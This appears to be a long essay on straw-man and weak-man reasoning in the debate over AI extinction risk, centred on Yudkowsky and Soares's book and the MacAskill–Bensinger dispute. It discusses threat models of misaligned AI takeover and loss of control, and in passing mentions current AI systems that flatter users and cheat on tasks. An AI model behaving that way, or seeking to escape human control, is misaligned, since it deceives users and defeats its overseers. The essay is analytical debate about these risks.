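People kept accusing the economist Bryan Caplan of attacking straw men when he criticised foolish views. He replied at Econlib (2015) that many foolish views are popular, and that it is fair to criticise a person for a ridiculous position they hold. When the target is a group, Caplan asks whether none, some, many or most of its adherents hold the position. If none do, the critic has attacked a straw man. Otherwise, the critic is unfair only if they overstate how common the position is.

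On this account, anyone who makes or denies a charge of straw-manning needs evidence about what people believe. Caplan applies this rule to his own side too. He thinks it is foolish to argue that the war on drugs is a failure because there are still drugs. But he has often heard libertarians make this argument, so he accepts that he can't fairly complain when critics attribute it to libertarians in general.

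The writer Julian Sanchez had made a related point in a July 2009 post on the weak man. The Dish's *The Weak Man Argument* (2009) quotes his example that the best arguments for Christianity may come from Aquinas or Augustine, but few people believe in it because they read either of them. A three-sentence argument is unlikely to be very good, but it spreads more easily than a long one, so the weaker argument is sometimes the more common one. A critic who wants to address what most people think may have to answer it.

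One of Caplan's readers objected that this is too lenient on critics. If a writer sets out to debunk a philosophy but answers only the bad arguments that most of its adherents accept, the reader said, the writer has shown only that most adherents believe foolish things, which is true of every philosophy. The reader is right about what such a critic can conclude, because counting adherents can show that the critic described the group fairly but not that the group's conclusion is false.

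Caplan also distinguishes a viewpoint's leading adherents from its most thoughtful ones. Criticising either group for a foolish view held by the rank and file is unfair only if that group rejects the view. He thinks leaders seldom reject it, because leadership depends largely on popularity. The most thoughtful adherents are more likely to reject it, so critics misrepresent them more often.

Caplan's list assumes that the foolish views come from ordinary supporters. In the AI debate, the most extreme claim comes from one of the movement's most prominent figures, and many less famous proponents do not share it. The list leaves out the risk that a critic will blame the rank and file for what a leader believes.

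### Why people who never held the view object

Moderates may object to an attack on pessimists even when the critic names the pessimists and quotes them correctly. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay *Weak Men Are Superweapons* suggests why. He defines the weak man as "a terrible argument that only a few unrepresentative people hold", which someone publicizes because it is easy to defeat. His main example is an atheist who attacks religion by pointing to the Westboro Baptist Church, which pickets soldiers' funerals. This is a weak man rather than a straw man because the church exists.

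Alexander thinks such attacks harm other believers in two ways. First, they change which examples come to mind. People think of a category in terms of its typical members, such as sparrows rather than ostriches for birds. If they hear about Westboro often enough, it may become their typical example of religion, and an ordinary Christian will have to start every speech by explaining that she doesn't picket funerals. Second, the attacks produce what he calls the inoculation effect. People who see a terrible argument for an idea refuted are more likely to doubt the idea later, even when they hear a much better argument for it.

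This gives ordinary believers a reason to defend people they disagree with. It also explains why "I only meant the extremists" often fails to calm anyone, since listeners expect the damage to spread whatever the speaker meant. Alexander supports this with illustrations but doesn't measure either effect. Still, a newspaper reader who has seen someone ridicule a prediction of certain extinction could easily have little patience for Carlsmith's six premises.

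Alexander also describes the opposite problem. Suppose members of the Westboro church throw bricks through an atheist's window, and when he complains, other religious people tell him to stop because he is making them look bad. He has a right to complain about the people who harmed him, even if his complaint unfairly damages others' reputations. Barnett and his colleagues can make a milder version of this defence, since they were answering an accusation against their own work, even if moderates would have worded the accusation differently.

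The Non Sequitur is less sympathetic to the bystanders. It argues that people who lose time and effort because of their group's bad members should have thought of that before associating with them. This is too harsh on AI safety researchers. They share a field with Yudkowsky because they study the same problem, and they could hardly avoid the association without giving up the work.

### Two scales for any target

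These writers define a weak man differently. For Talisse and Aikin, the target is weak compared with the other arguments on its side. Alexander's definition adds that few people hold it. Weak arguments can be very common and strong ones very rare, so a critic needs to ask separately how defensible a target is and how representative it is of the people on that side.

| | Many proponents hold it | Few proponents hold it |
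|---|---|---|
| **Hard to refute** | A refutation would answer both the best case and the usual one. | A refutation would answer the best case, but not the reasons most proponents have. |
| **Easy to refute** | The target is fair if the critic admits that better arguments exist. | The target is a weak man if the critic claims to have answered the whole side. |

A critic arguing with one person only needs to address a position that person holds. Whether the person is representative matters when the critic makes a claim about a group.

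Surveys can help measure how representative a view is, but not how defensible it is. One reason to think the pessimistic thesis is less defensible than the moderate one is that it claims more. Yudkowsky and Soares have to rule out nearly every way humanity might survive, while MacAskill does not. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that they have done this, and that moderates have failed to follow the argument to its end. A critic who calls the pessimists' book a weak man takes a side in that dispute.

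### One sentence, four readings

The sentence "AI safety researchers believe we are all going to die" doesn't specify how many researchers believe this, and journalists often write this way. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, for example, opens with "a cadre of critics" who rose to fame "claiming AI would soon kill us". Whether such a sentence is fair depends on how many people the reader takes it to describe.

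If the claim is about all AI safety researchers, it is false, because Shlegeris, for one, thinks humanity's survival is uncertain.

If it means most of them, the available evidence is against it. The median estimate at the 2026 summit was well below 50%, and only two of Ngo's five clusters think doom is more likely than not. Neither source is a proper census, but a critic who writes "most" needs evidence. Without it, the critic is presenting a minority's view as the majority's, which Caplan calls unfair.

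The claim that researchers expect everyone to die is roughly true if it means some researchers. A critic can fairly say that some researchers expect this and explain why they are wrong. But a critic who goes on to conclude that nobody needs to worry about AI is using those researchers as a weak man, provided that other proponents have better arguments.

The reading about the best-known proponents is the hardest to judge. Yudkowsky is well known, so a critic who answers him by name, as Barnett and colleagues did, has chosen a fair target. But Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are also among the best-known proponents, and Bengio's estimate of the risk is far from certainty. It would therefore be false to attribute Yudkowsky's view to the best-known proponents as a group, and the critic should name him instead.

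Even then, the sentence leaves out a condition. Walton cites two theorists of argument, van Eemeren and Grootendorst, who list omitting qualifications as one way to distort an opponent's view. The pessimistic thesis is conditional, and Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt because they think people can still prevent the catastrophe. A critic who drops the "if" makes their thesis sound like an unconditional prediction, which is a straw man even of the pessimists.

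Critics can state how many proponents hold a view, and on what condition, without weakening their criticism. For example, a hostile article in Salon (2024) attributes to "many doomers" the view that if we create human-level AI in the near future without knowing how to align it, the default outcome will be total human extinction. At the other extreme, Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes the community as believing that AI "could get so good it could be bad". Almost every proponent would accept that description, but it gives a critic very little to refute.

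Many statements by individual researchers fall between these two. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who wrote that if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects us to lose control of it permanently. In that case, he added, "most people could die". To use this as support for "we are all going to die", a critic would have to drop the "if", and change "could" to "will" and "most people" to "everyone".

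A critic can also produce a straw man by combining views that different researchers really hold. The logician Augustus De Morgan described this error in 1847, in a passage that Walton quotes. A critic takes one premise from some members of a party and another from others, and attributes the conclusion to the whole party, although every member may reject it. Suppose one researcher thinks superintelligence will arrive within five years but that people will probably manage to control it. Another thinks it would kill everyone but is at least a century away. A critic who combines the first researcher's date with the second's prediction might write that "AI safety researchers believe we will all be dead in five years", which neither researcher believes.

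A person who calls the original sentence a straw man could therefore be making any of four complaints. If they mean that nobody holds the view, a quotation from Yudkowsky comes close to proving them wrong. If they mean that they don't hold it themselves, the evidence is what they have said and written. If they mean that most proponents don't hold it, settling the matter takes a survey. If they mean that a better argument exists, they need to produce it. Critics and moderates can easily misunderstand each other, because quoting Yudkowsky shows that someone holds the view, while the moderate may have meant that most proponents don't.

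## What refuting one version does to the others

Suppose a critic quotes Yudkowsky and Soares accurately and shows that they are wrong. Whether MacAskill or Carlsmith should change their minds depends on what the critic has shown, because some refutations damage every version of the case for AI risk and others only one.

### Bold claims and well-supported claims

People may call a claim "strong" because it is bold, meaning that it rules out many possibilities, or because it has good evidence behind it. Bold claims are harder to support because there are more ways for them to be false. The pessimistic thesis is bolder than the moderate thesis, so it needs better evidence, and calling it "the strong version" can make it sound as if it already has that evidence.

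If the risk is at least 90%, it is also at least 5%. A critic who shows that the risk is below 5% therefore refutes both the pessimistic thesis and the moderate one. Showing only that it is below 90% refutes the pessimistic thesis but not the moderate one, because the risk could still be 50% or 10%.

This reasoning works only if both claims concern the same outcome, period and conditions. For example, someone who thinks there is only a 4% chance that anyone will build a superintelligence this century can accept the pessimistic thesis and still put this century's risk from superintelligence below 5%.

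Critics sometimes dispute how likely superintelligence is to arrive and think they have answered the conditional claim that it would be deadly if somebody built it. The post *Why I am not an AI extinction cautionista* suggests that it may be very hard for AI to improve itself, and that surpassing the ablest humans may take some undiscovered ingredient. Both points would make a catastrophe less likely, but neither affects the conditional claim. A commenter on the post thought that proponents argue most clearly for that claim, but that whether doom is likely if development continues with modern methods matters more for decisions.

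The entailment also holds only between the claims, not between the arguments for them. If Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is sound, it supports both the bold claim and the modest one, even if Carlsmith's argument fails. To refute both claims, the critic needs a positive reason to think the risk is low.

Barnett and colleagues object to the book's claim as "an extreme thesis of total catastrophe on an extraordinarily weak evidential foundation". They accept that AI systems already flatter users and cheat on tasks, and that this is concerning, but they see a huge difference between such faults and the conclusion that AI will kill everyone. In their closing remarks, they don't discuss the moderate thesis, which lies somewhere between the two.

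Some of their reasons do bear on it, though. They expect AIs to spend a long time at a middle level of power, where, like Microsoft, they would be hard to shut down but unable to take over the world. During that time, developers could find and correct faults. If this is right, Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong that alignment must work on the first try, and moderates have a reason to lower their estimates too. But to bring the risk below 1%, the bottom of MacAskill's range, Barnett and his colleagues would have to show that developers will almost always use that time well. A commenter on the post *Against doom and pause AI* compared the dispute to an argument about a bridge. One side says that engineers could build it on the first attempt, which could be true even if the other side is right that teams racing to finish with too little time and money will probably make a critical error.

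### Three routes to catastrophe

A proponent's p(doom) usually combines several ways for things to go wrong. Suppose a moderate and a pessimist both consider three: a deliberate takeover by misaligned AI, a gradual loss of control in an automated economy, and people using AI to make weapons that cause extinction. They disagree only about the takeover. The figures below are invented and assume that somebody builds superintelligence.

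| | Moderate | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate takeover | 10% | 90% |
| Gradual loss of control | 8% | 8% |
| Weapons | 5% | 5% |
| **At least one of the three** | **about 21%** | **about 91%** |
| At least one, once a critic has wholly refuted the takeover route | about 12.6% | about 12.6% |
| Fall in percentage points | about 9 | about 79 |

The totals assume that the routes are independent, so learning whether one leads to catastrophe doesn't change the probability that the others do. Humanity survives only if it escapes all three. For the moderate, the probability of survival is 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.95, or about 79%, which leaves a 21% risk. For the pessimist, it is 0.10 × 0.92 × 0.95, or about 9%, which leaves a 91% risk.

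The same refutation lowers the pessimist's risk estimate by 79 percentage points and the moderate's by 9. The critic can reasonably feel that they have won a great victory even though the moderate can reasonably feel that little has changed. Both proponents now put the risk at 12.6%, which is still well within MacAskill's range.

A partial refutation might not affect the moderate. If the critic shows only that nobody can justify more than 10% for a takeover, the pessimist's overall estimate falls from 91% to 21%, but the moderate's stays the same because the moderate already gave a takeover 10%.

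The pessimist in this example relies almost entirely on one route. Another pessimist might give each of the three routes 55%, which also comes to about 91%. Refuting one route would lower this person's estimate by only 11 points, to about 80%. Some defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares think the book makes this second kind of case. According to *More reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the reviewer Steven Byrnes agreed with about 90% of the book and rejected some steps in its reasoning, but stressed that its conclusions were overdetermined, or supported by more than enough reasons. *The title is reasonable* praises the book for giving "disjunctive arguments", any one of which could be enough. A critic who refutes one argument should therefore check how much of the pessimist's confidence depended on it.

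### When the routes share a premise

Arguments about AI are rarely independent. One argument in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* is that highly capable AI agents with the wrong goals will end up in control. Another is that humans dominate other animals because they think and coordinate better, so a "species" with greater abilities would dominate humans. Both need the premise that greater ability brings control. One objection in the post to the first argument is that ability is only one of many forms of power and may not outweigh the others. This objection also counts against the second argument.

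The three-route example changes if all the routes depend on one premise. Suppose the moderate thinks the premise is 50% likely to be true. If it is true, the routes have probabilities of 20%, 16% and 10%, independently of one another. If it is false, none of them can happen. Each route then has the same overall probability as before, and the total is still about 20%. Refuting the takeover route alone leaves about 12%, much as before, but refuting the premise removes the whole risk.

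Refuting a premise that the moderate and the pessimist both need also removes the pessimist's whole risk. Someone who gives a single route a 90% probability must give any premise it needs at least 90%, so the pessimist is more committed to the premise than the moderate is. A critic who wants to answer both would do best to look for premises that both need.

Few premises support every route, however. The argument that AI will deliberately take over depends heavily on Grace's premise that superhuman systems will probably be goal-directed, but malicious people could use an AI with no goals of its own to design a weapon. A long list of arguments may also depend on fewer assumptions than it seems to. *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* complains that Yudkowsky's well-known *A List of Lethalities* never organises its claims into a single argument. It also says the list relies on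 assumptions that conflict with reality, including an analogy with human evolution, a very fast rise in AI abilities, and the difficulty of seeing what happens inside AI systems. If that is right, a critic could answer much of the list by refuting a few assumptions.

A refutation can also make another route more likely. If researchers proved that AI systems will always obey their users, a deliberate takeover would become much less likely, but malicious users would have a more reliable tool. Suppose the moderate drops the takeover route and doubles the probability of the weapons route from 5% to 10%. The total then falls from 21% to about 17%, instead of to 12.6%. *Varieties of doom* describes the parts of doom as entangled in a way that a single p(doom) doesn't convey.

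### Which policies need the bold claim

In *Against doom and pause AI*, SE Gyges sets out an argument whose one premise is that sufficiently advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone. Its conclusion is that the only rational response is to ban AI for a long time or forever. Gyges rejects the premise and infers that the conclusion is wrong too. That doesn't follow, because refuting the premise removes only one reason for a ban, and people can have others. The planner in Growiec and Prettner's model, for example, might decide never to build transformative AI even if the risk of extinction were small.

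The refutation does weaken the claim that only a ban could work. If doom is far from certain, something less than a ban might be enough, and anyone who makes that claim has to show that lesser measures would fail.

| Conclusion | What it needs | What happens if the pessimistic thesis fails |
|---|---|---|
| Only a global halt can help | Near-certain catastrophe if anyone builds superintelligence, whatever precautions they take | It loses its main support |
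| A global halt is the best choice | A substantial risk, a halt that would work, and benefits that outweigh its costs | It may survive, but its defenders have to weigh the costs |
| Governments and companies should make a large precautionary effort | A substantial risk, and measures that would reduce it | It survives |

Gyges also argues separately against a ban. On this view, AI is roughly a normal science like physics or biology, though perhaps more dangerous, and campaigning for a ban makes it harder to introduce better measures such as safety evaluations and rules for releasing models. Moderates should take this argument seriously because it doesn't depend on the pessimistic thesis. But it is largely a claim about politics, and it needs evidence that campaigns for a ban hinder those measures.

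The modest claim is enough to justify a lot of safety work. In the Future of Humanity Institute's interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel, a research fellow there, wanted people to analyse the arguments much better before he would feel comfortable telling others to leave valuable work and switch to AI. He still supported the continued growth of AI safety as a field. These positions are consistent, because it takes more evidence to show that one problem is by far the most important in the world than to show that more people should work on it.

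A reader of *Why I am not an AI extinction cautionista* made a similar point about the post's suggestion that AI may struggle to improve itself. The reader argued that the world will badly need alignment research if self-improvement turns out to be easy, and that researchers will only have wasted some time if it turns out to be hard. The reader concluded that the post argued against doom but not against the need for alignment work. This reasoning supports research much better than it supports a halt, because unnecessary research would waste relatively little, while an unnecessary halt would also deprive people of whatever good AI could have done.

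*Varieties of doom* gives a p(doom) of 12% and rejects the idea that anyone above 10% is a "doomer" whose actions are already decided. Two people at 12% could want quite different policies if one thinks safety testing would remove most of the risk and the other thinks it would remove almost none of it.

### Is it suspicious to have so many arguments?

The case for AI risk is harder to refute because it can be argued in many ways, and some critics think this should count against it. When proponents give many different arguments for the same conclusion, Barnett and his co-founder Ege Erdil suspect motivated reasoning, in which people settle on a belief and then look for reasons to hold it. Erdil contrasts the proponents with economists, who tend to give the same few reasons for thinking tariffs are harmful, such as the gains countries make by specialising and trading.

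Gyges summarizes the blogger 1a3orn's essay *On Those Undefeatable Arguments for AI Doom* as arguing that people believe in inevitable doom more because it is a compelling meme than because any particular argument convinced them. Gyges thinks the essay makes a good case that having a lot of arguments is not a merit.

Combining many arguments calls for caution because small overestimates add up. If someone gives ten independent arguments a 5% chance each of being right, the chance that at least one is right is about 40%. If the correct figure for each is 0.5%, that chance is only about 5%. An overestimate of 4.5 percentage points would hardly matter for one argument, but across ten it raises the total by about 35 points.

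In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), Richard Ngo listed six arguments for making AI safety a priority and wrote that a person could believe any one of them without believing the others. One was that nobody knows how to make an agent pursue a goal they have chosen. Another was that no human's values are safe enough to govern the world for millions of years, even if AI carries them out perfectly. Ngo considered the number of arguments weak evidence against their quality. He wrote that it is a warning sign when a field's conclusions stay the same while its reasons change.

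The post *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* follows this pattern. It calls the existing arguments on both sides bad, and says that the argument about evolution in Yudkowsky and Soares's book implies the opposite of what they conclude. It still judges that AI will probably kill or disempower everyone unless people design it not to or never create it, and it offers a new argument for this. The new argument might be sound, but readers can reasonably ask why the post keeps the conclusion after rejecting all the earlier arguments for it.

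Proponents have three replies. One is that AI safety is a young field studying something that doesn't exist yet, so researchers naturally disagree about mechanisms. Ngo, who credits the idea to Beth Barnes, imagines people in the 1930s worrying about nuclear weapons. They might have feared deliberate use, an accident, a chain reaction much larger than anyone expected, or political instability. Their reasons would have been as varied as those of AI safety researchers, and their overall concern would have been valid.

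This shows that varied arguments can accompany a real danger, and explains why tariffs are a poor comparison, since economists have a great deal of data on trade. But Ngo chose a case in which the danger turned out to be real. To know how much we can infer from variety, we would also need to check whether people who raised false alarms had equally varied reasons. The reply also creates a problem for the pessimists. If researchers can't agree on how a catastrophe would happen because they understand the subject poorly, it is hard to see how any of them could be almost certain that it will.

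Another reply is that the arguments have a common core. *The basic case for doom* says that Yudkowsky's parables and philosophical asides obscure a short, plausible argument that begins with people building superintelligent AI that pursues long-term goals. Grace's outline has much the same structure. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists Christiano, Yudkowsky, Ajeya Cotra and Nick Bostrom as having discussed the argument about AI agents favourably, though they disagree about much else.

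When proponents are accused of having too many arguments, their best answer, at least for AI takeover, is that the arguments share a core. This answer covers misuse less well, and agreement on the steps can hide disagreement about how likely each step is. If the arguments do share a core, a critic who refutes it has refuted most of them. A proponent who gives this answer can't then call the arguments independent when one of them fails.

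The last reply is that sceptics disagree among themselves too. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* collects objections that range from the observation that market prices don't suggest superintelligence is near to the theory that people invent AI doom because they need something like a god. If a variety of reasons is a sign of motivated reasoning, sceptics are open to the same charge. The charge is then less useful against one side, but that is no reason to believe in AI risk. Many sceptics could also point to a common core of their own, the expectation that developers will make AI safe by testing and correcting it, as engineers have done with other technologies.

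Checking whether people change their estimates when an argument fails is a fairer test than counting arguments. Gyges applies this test to the fear that an AI in someone's basement could rapidly improve itself and overtake the world. Modern AI needs so much electricity and computing power that perhaps five companies do frontier research, so anyone who was worried partly about basements should now be less worried. Gyges says proponents have not changed their position, and infers that it was never based on evidence.

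The conclusion does not necessarily follow. An AI could still improve itself inside a large company's data centre, and a proponent may have lowered one part of their estimate while raising another because AI advanced faster than they expected. A single p(doom) figure does not show whether this happened. Readers could check if proponents gave a figure for each route and named the premises that the routes share.

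## When moderates disown the pessimists' claims

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025, and some of its sharpest reviews came from people who also fear an AI takeover. They rejected the pessimistic thesis about two months before Barnett and his colleagues attacked it. The argument that followed was mostly about what the reviewers believed, and both sides complained of straw men.

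### MacAskill's review and Bensinger's reply

MacAskill posted a short review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book on Twitter, where it got more than 100,000 views. He was disappointed by the book and thought this was a shame because "the risk of misaligned AI takeover is enormously important". He thought its analogy with evolution was poor because engineers have tools that evolution lacked. He also thought the book skipped the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, when people could use each generation of AI to help align the next. He added that an AI with somewhat wrong goals might dislike risk and prefer a deal with humans to an attempted takeover.

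MacAskill was just as negative about the book's remedy, which is for governments everywhere to make it illegal for AI companies to charge ahead as they have been doing. He replied that this was "extremely unlikely to happen", distracted from other measures, and could do harm if governments handled it badly. For example, if a halt gave lagging companies time to catch up, more of them would be racing when it ended.

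Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered with a much longer post. He read MacAskill as agreeing that companies were racing to build something that threatened the whole world, and as "more or less calling on governments to sit back and let it happen". He then listed the beliefs under which this position would make sense: that alignment is easy enough to solve with the help of weak AI systems, that progress will be gradual enough to leave time for it, that even the least careful companies will be competent, and that whoever ends up with a superintelligence will use it wisely. Bensinger doubted that anyone could be more than 90% sure of all this, which left at least a one-in-ten chance of ruin. He added that people would stop their family from boarding a plane with those odds of crashing.

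MacAskill had stated few of these beliefs. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought Bensinger had relied too heavily on the paragraph about the remedy. Taken literally, that paragraph meant opposing any law that would stop companies from carrying on as before, which Habryka agreed would be crazy. But he thought MacAskill had probably meant to reject only the book's own plan, which sets a very low limit on how many advanced chips anyone may own. Bensinger then added a note to the top of his post saying he might have misunderstood.

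Shlegeris raised this privately with Bensinger, who later published the conversation. Shlegeris had thought the description of MacAskill's views was "a ridiculous straw man", and had at first wondered whether Bensinger was being dishonest. He asked how Bensinger had interpreted the line about takeover risk being enormously important. Bensinger said it hadn't stood out to him. He had read it as MacAskill distancing himself from complete sceptics, and thought a person might politely use those words for a risk of 1 in 10,000. Shlegeris guessed that MacAskill put the risk at about 5%.

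Shlegeris thought that when someone says things will probably be fine because of some feature of the world, MIRI staff habitually hear a plan that is guaranteed to work. For example, MacAskill had described how each generation of AI might help to align the next, and Bensinger, in his answer to Habryka, wrote that this sounded like a proposal to advance AI as fast as possible.

MacAskill eventually replied himself and went through the views he thought Bensinger had wrongly attributed to him:

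| Bensinger's reading | What MacAskill said he thinks |
|---|---|
| Governments should let the race continue. | He rejects this, and has written about the need to slow down the period when AI improves fastest. |
| AI systems that do AI research won't speed up progress very much. | He expects massive acceleration. His best guess is three to five years' progress in one year, and he gives a much larger jump a 10–20% chance. |
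| Governments should not monitor computing power. | He wants society to have more options, including this one. |
| The people who build superintelligence will use it wisely. | He expects humanity to make a mess of the future even if alignment succeeds. |
| Humanity should stake everything on one plan. | He thinks the book comes closer to this than he does. |

He admitted that he had worded the passage on regulation badly. He also had some sympathy with the complaint that his review didn't sound alarmed enough, since many readers would not know his broader views. He meant his 1–40% range for takeover to cover several moderates, including Shlegeris and Christiano. He is more optimistic than they are, and had put the risk at 1–10% on a podcast.

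Bensinger was partly right, because MacAskill did not want the companies stopped immediately. In the same reply, MacAskill said that he often changes his mind about whether faster AI development would be good at present, but currently leans towards thinking it would be mildly good. He reasoned that an earlier start would spread the most dangerous period over more time and that society would recognize the problem sooner.

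### Bensinger's complaint about MacAskill

Bensinger thought that MacAskill had been "strawmanning MIRI a dozen different ways", and he found it odd that so few people cared. One of his examples was MacAskill's criticism that the book relies on a sudden jump in AI's abilities. In the book's fictional disaster, AI progress stalls at about human level and humanity loses anyway.

Another example was how much people can learn from today's systems. MacAskill had quoted Christiano's summary of Yudkowsky's view, which was that nobody can learn *anything* about alignment from failures before the first critical attempt. One reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's position is closer to saying that nobody can learn *enough*. This distortion matters because showing that researchers have learned something useful would refute the first claim but not the second.

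MacAskill replied that the thesis didn't hold up even with the weaker wording. Researchers might get help from AI systems at about human level, gain time by keeping those systems under control, or make deals with misaligned ones. He asked how anyone could be so confident that all of this would be insufficient, and that only a global moratorium would make a difference. A commenter asked in return how anyone could be confident that it would be sufficient.

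What each person has to show depends on what they are defending. MacAskill can doubt that the work will almost certainly fail without showing that it will succeed. But if he wants development to continue, he also has to explain why the remaining risk is worth taking.

Both men misdescribed their opponent, but Bensinger's error was larger because he attributed a whole policy to someone who rejected it. He later said he should have given MacAskill a series of dilemmas and asked which side he chose, instead of publishing a best guess.

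### Asking a language model

Shlegeris also asked language models whether Bensinger had summarised MacAskill fairly. He reported that they found the summary inaccurate and unfair from the review alone, and that Claude's impression was much the same as his. He took this as evidence that he wasn't just relying on what he knew from talking to MacAskill.

MacAskill used GPT-5 Pro to summarise the book's argument, then had it summarise what readers would think the book was about. According to the second summary, readers would see a manifesto warning that "any superintelligent AI will wipe us out" unless governments banned frontier AI and were prepared to bomb rogue data centres.

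Neither summary includes the book's condition about present techniques. MacAskill had turned to the model to avoid misrepresenting the book, but the model left out a qualification that a fair critic should keep. The second summary may still be a good prediction, since the book's title also leaves out the condition.

A language model can point out a sentence that a hurried reader missed, which would have helped Bensinger. It is unreliable for settling a dispute between two people, because the way one of them words the question can influence the answer. It also can't show what a writer believes but didn't write down. Bensinger expected most readers of MacAskill's review to get the same impression he did, and the best way to find out would have been to ask some of them.

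### What a reviewer owes the book

Once they had cleared up the misreadings, Bensinger said he thought MacAskill and MIRI agreed that the situation is crazy and the companies are wildly irresponsible. He thought they also agreed that a slowdown or halt would be good in principle, that the world might need one at some point, and that governments should get heavily involved and monitor computing power. He said MIRI cared far more about these points than about whether the risk was 20–50% or much higher.

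Shlegeris agreed that the weaker claims mattered most for decisions. But Yudkowsky and Soares had built their book around a stronger claim, that on current trends superintelligence is "overwhelmingly likely to lead to misaligned AIs that kill everyone". He and MacAskill thought the book failed to justify it. Shlegeris held that reviewers can reasonably respond to the claim a book emphasises, rather than to claims it could have emphasised.

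Bensinger called this "100% reasonable" but thought reviewers should also stress the shared claims, especially on Twitter, where readers have less context than on LessWrong. *More reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the writer Aella, who made the same complaint with an analogy. A man writes a book to warn the public about an approaching asteroid, and his fellow scientists respond that the book isn't very good and the asteroid is 20% slower. She wanted reviewers to begin by saying they were very worried about the asteroid too.

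Shlegeris is right that reviewers can fairly judge the book Yudkowsky and Soares wrote. If reviewers had to answer a more modest book that the two might have written instead, nobody could criticise the actual thesis, and people who had already objected to it would seem to have attacked a straw man. Aikin and Casey warn about this harm to earlier critics.

Bensinger is right about what the public is likely to learn. MacAskill expressed his own worry in part of one sentence, so vaguely that Bensinger read it as 1 in 10,000 and Shlegeris as 5%. A number would have prevented much of the dispute. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called the book deeply flawed, showed that a hostile reviewer can do what Bensinger asked. According to *More reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he began by listing points on which he agreed with the book, including that nobody has solved alignment,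 that superintelligence might come relatively soon, and that governments should be more concerned.

But Bensinger's advice also applies to the book. If the modest claims matter most for decisions, Yudkowsky and Soares could have focused on them. Their best defence is that they believe the stronger claim and should say so, but moderates can then say just as plainly that they don't believe it. The strength of the claim also matters more than Bensinger allowed, because the points both sides accept don't show that only a global halt can help. MacAskill said he knew of nobody who put the chance of ruin at 10% and also thought that only a moratorium could reduce it.

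### What other moderates rejected

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier counts herself among the people who seriously worry about superintelligent AI. She thinks future systems have a real chance of taking over the world, and she agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that today's methods for correcting chatbots may not work on much more capable systems. But she rejects the claims that doom is certain and that studying current AI is useless, as well as the proposal to forbid anyone to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

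Collier knew that some people in AI safety were tempted to welcome the book because it would draw attention to the risk. She replied that "details matter," because slightly different stories about how AI might take over call for different research and policies.

She thinks the book's biggest weakness is that Yudkowsky and Soares don't change their minds when the facts change. In 2008 Yudkowsky was writing about AI systems that programmers would code by hand, and the two now reach the same conclusions about neural networks, which work very differently.

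Collier also objected that the book's argument depends on AI advancing very suddenly from below human level to far above it, but that the book offers little argument that this will happen. Yudkowsky told her that his argument doesn't depend on it. She wrote that a sudden advance plays a major role in the book's disaster story, but she seems to be mistaken about that, since Bensinger and *More reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* both describe the story as having no such advance.

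Collier has a better argument that doesn't rely on the story. If AI improves gradually, people should get more than one chance to align it. Max Harms of MIRI disagreed in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He argued that people might learn something from a weaker AI's failed takeover, but that if they then build a misaligned system able to take over, it will. In a comment on his post, Collier suspected that this was the real point of disagreement. She added that she wouldn't have thought the book made a strong case for its conclusions even if she had accepted all of them.

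Scott Alexander, whose essay on weak men explains why moderates dislike being judged by extremists, was much friendlier to the book. In his review he described himself as "a boring moderate with a sub-25% p(doom)" who is on good terms with AI companies. While helping to give out grants, he had asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of newer groups with better connections, and it answered "moral clarity". Alexander admitted that most people in AI safety, including him, are uncertain and confused. He found one technical breakthrough in the book's disaster story too convenient. As Collier notes, he still recommended the book to general readers, although he was much less certain than its authors about the main premise.

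The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog went furthest in the other direction. He suggested a rival title beginning *If Anyone Builds It, Low Odds Anyone Dies*, followed by a prediction of serious challenges that would call for global cooperation. He put the chance that misaligned AI would kill or disempower everyone at 2.6%, and the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%. Together these are roughly 10%, so a critic who quoted only the 2.6% would make him sound much less worried than he is. One reply to his review pointed out that he was more confident of a good outcome than the average expert, and far more so than Alexander, even though he had accused Yudkowsky and Soares of overconfidence.

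Moderates raised different objections. One reader compared the reviews of the book by MacAskill, Shlegeris and Kelsey Piper (in The Argument) and found no specific objection that all three made. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris praised the book's treatment of evolution, which MacAskill had thought especially weak. Piper seemed much more open to a ban than either of them. Shlegeris replied that he had often discussed the subject with both, and that their positions were similar but they had emphasised different disagreements.

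A critic therefore can't treat one moderate's review of the book as representative of moderates' replies. The reviewers all reject near-certainty, but a critic can't infer from this which of the book's arguments they accept.

### Two suspicious ways to disown a claim

A critic may wonder whether moderates are sanewashing an embarrassing movement, which means replacing its actual claim with a milder one and presenting the milder one as what the movement meant all along. During the American protests of 2020, for example, some activists wanted to abolish the police, while sympathisers told doubters that the slogans meant moving part of the police budget to social services. The sympathisers may have sincerely supported that policy, but they were wrong about what those activists wanted.

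Telling a critic that Yudkowsky and Soares only mean that the risk is worryingly high makes their book sound more moderate than it is. *More reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports that the book's advertising campaign used the slogan "we wish we were exaggerating". Marcus warned his readers that Yudkowsky and Soares were not joking about the title.

MacAskill did the opposite. He wrote that he would have had no objection if the book's core message had been merely that the risk is worryingly high, but that it was not. He presented the milder view as his own and attributed the bold one to Yudkowsky and Soares.

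The other manoeuvre is the motte-and-bailey, in which a person makes a bold claim, retreats to a safe one when challenged, and returns to the bold claim once the challenger has gone. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named it after a kind of medieval castle, in which the bailey is a pleasant courtyard that is hard to defend and the motte is a fortified mound where nobody would choose to live. For example, a proponent might tell an audience that AI will kill everyone, answer an objection by saying that even a small risk deserves attention, and then repeat the original claim to the next audience.

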